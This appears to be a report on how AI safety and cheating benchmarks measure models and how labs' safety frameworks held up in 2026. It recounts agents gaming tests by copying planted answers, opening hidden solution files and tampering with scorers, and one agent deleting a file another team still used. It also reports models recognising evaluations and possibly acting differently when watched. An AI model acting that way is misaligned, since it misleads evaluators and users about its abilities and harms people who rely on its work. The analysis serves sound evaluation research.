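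The cheating rate on BaitBench doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in everyday use, because every task contained a shortcut as bait. An agent that takes every shortcut it finds will cheat in most BaitBench runs but almost never on a benchmark with few shortcuts.

### What cheating does to METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR estimates it from more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. One way to write the underlying curve is

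chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer.

In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more often than any public model METR had evaluated. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Notes from the Circus quotes the figure with these runs left out, about 71 hours, but leaving them out discarded some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use.

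A moderate amount of cheating can produce such a large range because the horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks. If b is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, the odds of success drop by about a third whenever a task doubles in length. A model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would complete 55% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 270 hours would complete 89%. Reclassifying about a third of the runs on such tasks from failures to successes is therefore enough to multiply the horizon by 24. The higher figures are also extrapolations, since no task in the set took people much more than a day.

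Counting a run with cheating as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving these runs out will probably overstate the model's ability if it cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the 270-hour figure puts it far ahead of both.

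### Do tests of cheating agree?

Buyers who want to know which models cheat least can now consult two public rankings. The Center for AI Safety released CheatBench in September 2026, and the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker with a reward-hacking test in December.

CheatBench plants a ready-made answer in each of its tasks, which cover ten kinds of work, including mathematics, programming and research. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) notes that the instructions don't expressly forbid using the answer, so a model has to infer that copying it would defeat the purpose. In one case, Anthropic's Opus failed seven times to design a protein, found another agent's designs, wrote that it should not look at them, and opened the file in its next step.

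Gray Swan's test has a wider scope. It runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It counts both tampering with the scorer and overstepping a boundary as cheating. For example, one agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios. The company keeps the test items private.

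The table combines the figures from Infobae and Gray Swan with later CheatBench results from IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* and further tracker results from Fakti.bg.

| Model family | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 11% (Opus 5.5) | 4.1% (Opus 5.5) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.2% (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Grok | 81.5% (Grok 4.6), later 78% (version not given) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
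| Gemini | 75% (version not given) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

In both tests, Grok cheated often and Opus 5.5 cheated comparatively little. The results for Astra differ sharply, and the newer version is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Gray Swan (2026) also lists the original GPT-6 Astra among the models with the lowest rates, all between 0.7% and 9.5%. Both results could be right, since a model might copy an answer that nobody has put off limits but refuse to tamper with a scorer. The Gemini row shows that a brand name predicts little, since one Gemini model cheated about eight times as often as another on the same test.

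A single percentage also hides a lot of variation within each test. On CheatBench, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and in 100% of knowledge-work tasks such as writing reports. On Gray Swan's test, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats occasionally in all of them. Cheating confined to one scenario is much easier to guard against.

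CheatBench's results also seem to have shifted within weeks. In September, Astra had the lowest rate of any model, at 48.2%. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in that round, so its rate must have been at least that high. IT Brew later reported a rate of 39% for the model. Meta may have quietly updated it under the same name, or the tasks, the scoring or the agent software may have changed. Anyone who quotes a CheatBench score should therefore give its date.

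Gray Swan has commercial ties to AI developers because it also carries out private evaluations for them. It says it pays for its public tests itself, keeps editorial control and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest. But the test items are private, so outsiders cannot check whether a scenario is fair.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it ran the same models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on several tests at about the same time. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, a programming test that an agent can pass only by violating the task's specification. None cheated on more than 2% of tasks in EvilGenie, another programming test, so both tests are effectively saturated, the first near the top of the scale and the second near the bottom.

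Roth and colleagues' own test adds a folder with the reference solution and the hidden tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. Software records whether the agent opens them, so no judge is needed, but the test misses every other way of cheating. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on this test and least often on ImpossibleBench. Results from only four models are weak evidence about rankings in general, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that each model has a single tendency to cheat that any good test would reveal.

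Even a recorded file access needs interpretation. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read the planted solution, told the user so and offered to start again without it. The software counts that as a hack, just as it would if the model had said nothing. The two cases are equally bad for a benchmark score, but the difference matters a great deal to a user deciding whether to trust the agent's work.

Instructions had a large effect on how often models opened the planted files. GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs with no warning, in 15.9% when asked generally to avoid unintended solutions, and in none when told not to open solution or test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened them in 16.3% of runs after being explicitly told to leave the folder alone. Roth and colleagues point out that the general request is the more realistic condition, because a benchmark's designers can't forbid a loophole they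 don't know about. A low rate on any of these tests may also reflect evaluation awareness, if the model recognised the trap.

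## Do safety benchmarks measure safety, and do they last?

CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker both test whether a model behaves well, but their results for GPT-6 Astra differed sharply. Safety benchmarks often disree, partly because they test different things under the same name. Some count how often a model produces harmful output, such as a biased answer, when nobody is trying to provoke it. Others test resistance to misuse, using jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) or prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). Still others test dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and on those tests a high score indicates greater risk.

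| What is tested | Example | What a reassuring result shows | What it leaves open | What an alarming result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | BBQ, questions that invite stereotyped answers | Harm is rare on prompts like these | Other topics, longer conversations, determined users | The model does harm under ordinary conditions, unless the grader is wrong |
| Resistance to misuse | InjecAgent, instructions planted where an agent will read them | These attacks mostly fail | Attacks outside the test | Some known attacks work |
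| Dangerous ability | Cybench, hacking exercises | The model failed at tasks that real harm would probably require | Better harnesses, deliberate underperformance | The test cannot rule the danger out, though real harm may take more |

A good result applies only to the conditions tested. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no harmful output, the true rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 0.3%, but the test gives no upper bound for other kinds of prompts. By contrast, a single working jailbreak is enough to show that someone can bypass the model's safeguards.

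### Does a test measure what it names?

Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. It is hard to establish for BBQ, for example, a widely used test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reads carelessly, so a high score could reflect fairness, good reasoning or both.

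Researchers can check for this by comparing tests. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same thing give similar results, and *discriminant validity* means that tests of different things agree less. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example that if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree.

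Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and applied this check to BBQ. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. On average, the correlation was 0.15 stronger for reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a commercial model, so buyers may be mistaking a reasoning score for a fairness score.

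Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how to justify a conclusion drawn from a score. A researcher states the conclusion precisely, lists the assumptions it depends on, gathers evidence for and against them, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Under this procedure, a BBQ score could support the claim that a model avoids unsupported guesses about people in short passages, but showing that the model is unbiased would take much more evidence.

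Few benchmark papers go that far. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and with a language model, then had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a language model benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks were a typical case, since people disagree about what "harmlessness" means. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

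Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers counted even weak evidence, such as an argument that the design reflected what users want. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject, which is the first step in checking convergence. These percentages are approximate because when two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 out of 1. The review covers language model benchmarks in general and ends with papers from 2024.

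### What safety benchmarks leave out

A review specifically of safety benchmarks followed in January 2026. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, searched machine learning, language processing and fairness venues and recorded the design of 210 benchmarks. They defined safety broadly, including fairness and privacy. Their main counts were:

- *Known risks.* 170 benchmarks (81%) tested only for risks that the designers had defined in advance. Another 33 searched for new forms of a known risk, and just two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour.
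- *Pass or fail.* 166 (79%) relied mainly or only on the share of passes and failures.
- *Severity.* 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.
- *Fixed data.* 186 (89%) used a set of test items that did not change.
- *Single turns.* 143 (68%) tested isolated exchanges rather than conversations or longer tasks.

Yu and colleagues stopped at 210 benchmarks because new batches had shown no new patterns since about the 160th. This method is sound for identifying which practices exist but less reliable for estimating how common each one is. Even so, a share as high as 89% is unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

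A benchmark's pass rate can mislead even when every answer is graded correctly, because it doesn't account for how often users make each kind of request or how much harm each failure does. Suppose that half of a benchmark's prompts ask for bad medical advice, which users request in one in 1,000 conversations, and half ask for help with forging documents, which they request in one in 100,000. Model A fails on 10% of the medical prompts and none of the forgery prompts, while model B fails on 10% of the forgery prompts and none of the medical ones. Both fail on 5% of the benchmark, but in a million real conversations, A would fail about 100 times and B about once. If a forged document does more than 100 times the harm of a piece of bad advice, B is more dangerous even though it fails less often. Yu and colleagues made a similar calculation with estimates of real use and found that systems with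 similar scores could differ tenfold in risk.

Nearly all the benchmarks (94%) came with some acknowledgement of uncertainty, but this was usually a disclaimer, which does not help a buyer judge whether a two-point difference between models means anything.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measured anything that ordinary capability tests did not. They gave each model a general ability score by combining its results on 12 capability benchmarks, weighted so that the score varied as much as possible between models. For chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in the capability results. They then correlated it with scores on each safety benchmark, oriented so that higher meant safer.

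| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering when the passage settles the matter | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotyped guesses | −0.37 |
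| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench behaved much like capability tests. Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. BBQ included clear questions only for comparison with the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the clear ones as a safety metric.

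A benchmark that correlates highly with ability can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the reason. But its score is weak evidence of special safety work, because a larger model would probably have scored higher anyway. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because random scores wouldn't correlate with ability either. The main limit on the study's headline finding is in the bottom rows of the table, where some kinds of safety were unrelated to ability and sycophancy got worse as models became more capable.

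Desai and colleagues later grouped benchmarks by the safety concept they claimed to test and found that benchmarks in the same group often ranked models quite differently. For refusal and bias, many of the correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. Some of the tests may be poor, or "bias" and "refusal" may each name several separate things, which Desai and colleagues consider plausible.

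A benchmark's scoring method may affect how it ranks models more than the concept it tests does. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if both used a language model as judge. After controlling for this, testing the same concept no longer made two benchmarks' rankings more alike. When scoring methods were divided into finer categories, the concept did have an effect, but only about half as large as the method's. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests.

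Models that score well on refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score, so that score means little without a second one for over-refusal.

The same trick works on R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated what a program would score if it answered "unsafe" every time. R-Judge reports F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

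F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. This gives it an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

The audit also compared R-Judge with two tests of agents' own behaviour, using the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish refusal from incompetence, so a weak model can look safe because it failed to complete the task. Incompetence cannot fully explain Llama-3.1-8B's result, however, since Mistral-Nemo did even worse on the science questions in GPQA and was among the least safe.

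*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) found a related problem in tests of agents that operate phones. Across eight models, general capability correlated at 0.91 with one of the paper's measures and at 0.24 with another. Correlations from so few models are unreliable. In the R-Judge audit, the correlation between two safety scores was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18.

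That audit did find that AgentHarm results correlated at 0.72 with results on a separate jailbreak test, after adjustment for general knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so safety test results can correlate when the tests measure the same behaviour. However, the audit was exploratory and ran each model only once per benchmark.

### Attackers who adapt

Defences that stop nearly every attack in a fixed test set often fail against attackers who study the defence and adapt their attacks to it. A fixed set can at best estimate how often attacks of the same kind will succeed. A real attacker can drop the attacks that fail, vary the ones that nearly work and try again.

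Attackers can succeed through persistence alone. If a model resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better. A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on published attacks, but this may not protect it against new ones. If it doesn't, the score is inflated in the same way as a contaminated capability score.

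MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, proposed a methodology for reproducible testing in February 2026. Reproducibility lets two laboratories check that they get the same result for the same model and attacks, and makes it easier to tell whether a new version has improved. But even a perfectly reproducible score covers only the attacks in the test. In narrow cases, certified robustness provides a mathematical guarantee against every attack of a defined type.

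Tests of safeguards also saturate. Anthropic built several new, more complex tests for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, because the older ones were close to saturation. A ceiling score on such a test can mean that the safeguards have improved or that the test's attacks have become too familiar.

### When a high score stops ruling danger out

Developers use tests of dangerous ability mainly to rule danger out. The reasoning has three steps:

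1. Anyone who could cause the serious harm could also do certain easier tasks.
2. The model cannot do those tasks, even with good tools and a real effort to bring out its ability.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause the serious harm.

If the model passes the easier tasks, the argument no longer works, but passing doesn't show that the model can do the harder ones. Someone who can solve hacking exercises may still be unable to take down a power grid. A saturated test therefore can't settle whether the model is dangerous, just when a developer most needs to know. Saturation here removes the evidence for a safety claim, whereas on a capability test it only makes it hard to say which model is best. Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks often depend on such safety claims.

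Claude Opus 4.6 reached this point in several areas at once. In its system card, the report that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic describes all its current cyber evaluations as saturated and no longer able to track progress. The model solved about 100% of Cybench, but an exercise counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts. A model with a 15% chance of success per attempt would score about 99%. This rule is reasonable for assessing a threat, because an attacker can also try again. Saturation is harder to accept for CyberGym, where the model scored 66% with one attempt per task. That leaves room for improvement unless many of the remaining tasks are faulty.

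Published solutions may have raised the model's Cybench score, as they raised scores in the cheating audits. That would make the model look more dangerous than it is, which is safer than making it look less dangerous, but the test still couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities. The problem continued with later models. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 100% on 35 Cybench exercises with a single attempt at each.

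Anthropic also has a threshold for automated AI research, which a model crosses if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores below which the company had planned to rule this out. Anthropic then relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools. Some thought it might with sufficiently powerful tools, and an experimental harness had more than doubled the model's performance on one test.

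Expert judgement can cover things that short tasks miss, such as whether a model stays on task for weeks. But it is harder to check, and these experts worked for the company that was about to release the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the assessment was difficult and subjective, and prepared a separate report on sabotage risk so that its compliance would not depend on this judgement alone.

For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic had a more direct test, a trial that measured how much a model helps experts. Opus 4.6 was slightly less useful than its predecessor and made errors that would have ruined the work. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the next threshold, but said this was less clear than it would like, partly because it knew too little about who might attempt such an attack and which abilities they lack. Adding test questions would not provide that information.

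Later system cards base their safety conclusions partly on comparisons with earlier models. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risk remained low with current safeguards. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used Claude Fable 5 as the reference, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk.

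A comparison takes less work than a full assessment and makes sense if the new model is no more capable than the older one. But any error in the older model's assessment carries over to the new one, and the comparison needs tests that are not yet saturated. The new model may also be more capable in the one area that matters, even if it is no more capable overall.

Under time pressure, Anthropic also relied on Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate the model. The company considered the risk low, partly because it had found no evidence that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals. But it warned that teams in a hurry may accept changes they don't fully understand.

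### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves in the test as it would in real use. This may not hold if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be under test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

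A simple formula shows how much such a rise could distort a result. If a model recognises a share a of the tests, misbehaves at rate q when it does and at rate p when it does not, the measured rate is

measured rate = aq + (1 − a)p.

Suppose the model misbehaves 10% of the time when it is unaware that it is being tested, and never when it is aware. If awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate would fall from 9.8% to 7.9%, an apparent improvement of about a fifth, even though the model's behaviour in real use had not changed. With awareness at 90%, the measured rate would be 1%.

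The usual reply is that awareness does not always change behaviour. If q equals p in the formula, awareness does no harm, however common it is. Anthropic judged that awareness had not distorted the results for Opus 4.6 much. Zvi agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* but added "Yet", suggesting that this could change.

A model can behave differently in a test than in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to weaken its awareness of being tested. Its behaviour then moved closer to what it would do in real use. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

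Even if models mentioned being tested less often, they might still recognise tests. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5, but further analysis inside and outside Anthropic suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Zvi expects later models to recognise tests more often and write about it less, in which case the count of written remarks would fall while the problem grew. Experiments that change a model's awareness and measure its behaviour are more informative, because they estimate the difference between q and p directly.

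## What happens to safety standards after they are adopted?

Capability thresholds depend on tests, and many of those tests had saturated by 2026. But a safety standard can also fail while its tests still work. A company may drop a promise, a legislature may postpone a legal requirement, and a signatory may miss a commitment that nobody enforces. The table gives a documented case of each, and one case in which a standard worked as written.

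| Outcome | Case | Reason the adopter gave |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can test the threshold any more | OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cyber ability as a precaution (February 2026) | It could not rule the level out |
| The adopter relaxes the requirement | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause (February 2026) | If careful developers paused alone, careless ones would set the pace |
| The deadline moves | The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI (July 2026) | The supporting technical standards were late |
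| A breach has no consequence | Anthropic missed its own testing deadline (2024) | The extra days allowed better tests, and the risk was minimal |
| The standard works as written | Anthropic built a promised attack-testing system before its deadline (October 2026) | It had met the goal it published in February |

### Thresholds that no test can settle

OpenAI's safety standard, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for cyber ability. A model is "High" if it removes a bottleneck for attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. METR notes that a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

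OpenAI's models went from one level to the other in about seven months:

- *5 February 2026.* OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the level.
- *7 August.* OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).
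- *1 September.* In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The version for the general public refuses advanced cyber requests.

The February and August decisions reversed the burden of proof. Once a model scores too high for the tests to rule out danger, the developer must either claim without good evidence that the model is still below the threshold or treat it as if it were above. OpenAI chose the second, safer option both times.

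The drawback of a precautionary label is that it gives little information about the model's ability. GPT-5.3-Codex may have been well below the High threshold, barely over it or far beyond it, so the seven months between the two labels don't measure how fast cyber ability grew.

"Critical" was also the highest level in the framework METR reviewed in December 2025. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define at least one tier that their model has not reached, so a signatory whose model reaches the top tier has to add a new one.

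Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it had trouble ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. In late February 2026, it redefined the threshold as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, it clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity.

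The clarification made a large difference. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which summarises an 11-week METR investigation. These estimates come from informal polls and interviews, but even if they were five times too high, productivity would have more than doubled. Progress in capabilities was much closer to the threshold. METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

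That interval includes 2, so it is unclear from the scores alone whether the rate has doubled. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for half to all of it, AI alone raised the rate by a factor of 1.45 to 1.9. But METR's comparison period is later than the one in the policy. Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up in 2024, so a comparison with 2018 to 2024 would probably give a higher figure.

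In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2 overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

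Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

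Anthropic may have conceded the point within days. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that by 10 November, the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing had changed from saying that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold to saying that it "has met" it. The article is AI-written and relays other organisations' reports, so the prospectus would be better evidence. If the account is right, the threshold still worked as a trigger, but perhaps almost four months after Anthropic had models that may have crossed it.

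### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The version in force until February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. PC Gamer quotes an earlier passage saying this would require Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

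Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding safety requirements are now in the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay development in two situations:

- *Anthropic is in the lead.* It has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
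- *Competitors are careful.* There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Suppose Anthropic and one competitor both have such a model, and the competitor has weak safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in this case, and the older policy would have required one if Anthropic's own safeguards were inadequate.

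Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful one stops, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

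The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and to admit when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any report that relies heavily on a comparison with competitors. A later revision let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

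Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the policy's most significant update yet. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any AI developer worthless. In a follow-up post, Zvi argues that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and calls the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

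Although Anthropic can reply that it had always called the policy a living document, a pledge to pause is mainly meant to bind a company when pausing would put it at a disadvantage, and competitive pressure was foreseeable. The collective action argument may be correct, and a candid policy is better than one the company would abandon under pressure. But the change also means that outsiders were wrong to treat the earlier pledge as firm.

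The rewrite also made compliance harder to check. Earlier versions listed specific controls for each safety level, so an outsider could in principle show that one was missing. Version 3.0 calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and asks for a strong argument instead. Competent reviewers can disagree about whether an argument is strong, as Anthropic points out.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone who claims a model has crossed one of these thresholds therefore has to say which version they mean.

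### Why the EU moved its deadlines

The EU AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, and others because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems classified by use and a year later for those in products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

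The European Commission justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards. The Act sets broad duties, such as achieving an appropriate level of accuracy, and harmonised standards are supposed to turn them into specifications. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the duty that standard covers. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until October 2025. The two bodies then adopted special measures to have the main standards ready by late 2026. Even a finished standard gives no presumption of compliance until the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

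The delay has some merit, because companies would otherwise have had to guess what regulators would accept. But Article 111 of the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start therefore lets more systems qualify. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to enforce the duties without standards or postpone them again.

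Companies also change their own deadlines. Anthropic's original policy required new tests every three months. In 2024, the company finished one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed tests. The reason is plausible, but an outside regulator might not have accepted it so readily.

### Commitments with and without penalties

The late tests were one of several shortfalls Anthropic disclosed in October 2024. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, which could have made the model look less dangerous than it was. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and changed its procedures. It faced no penalty, and outsiders might never have learned of the shortfalls if it hadn't disclosed them.

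At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The original sixteen were to publish by the next summit, in February 2025. By December 2025, METR counted only twelve companies with a published framework, though it may not have counted every relevant document. The commitments contain no penalty for companies that publish nothing.

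In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and form a board committee. The accord has the same weakness because it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), although President Trump called it "morally binding". Gizmodo reported that in October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but the appointment does not make the accord enforceable.

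Audits are more useful when someone can compel them. Illinois law requires the developers it covers to be audited. In the EU, a company that breaches the AI Act's high-risk duties faces a fine under Article 99 of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Digital Omnibus postponed those duties, so the fines for breaching them are postponed too.

Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. The developer may change its framework but must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. The penalties may encourage vague commitments, since a developer that promises less is less likely to violate its framework.

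The law doesn't necessarily cover a company's best-known promises, either. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic addresses the requirements of laws such as Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance documents, so a breach of the policy is not automatically a breach of the framework that California enforces.

### Did standards cause the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. If a standard required these pauses, it should have specified the trigger and the response beforehand. The Hugging Face incident is a good test of this because it preceded several of the pauses.

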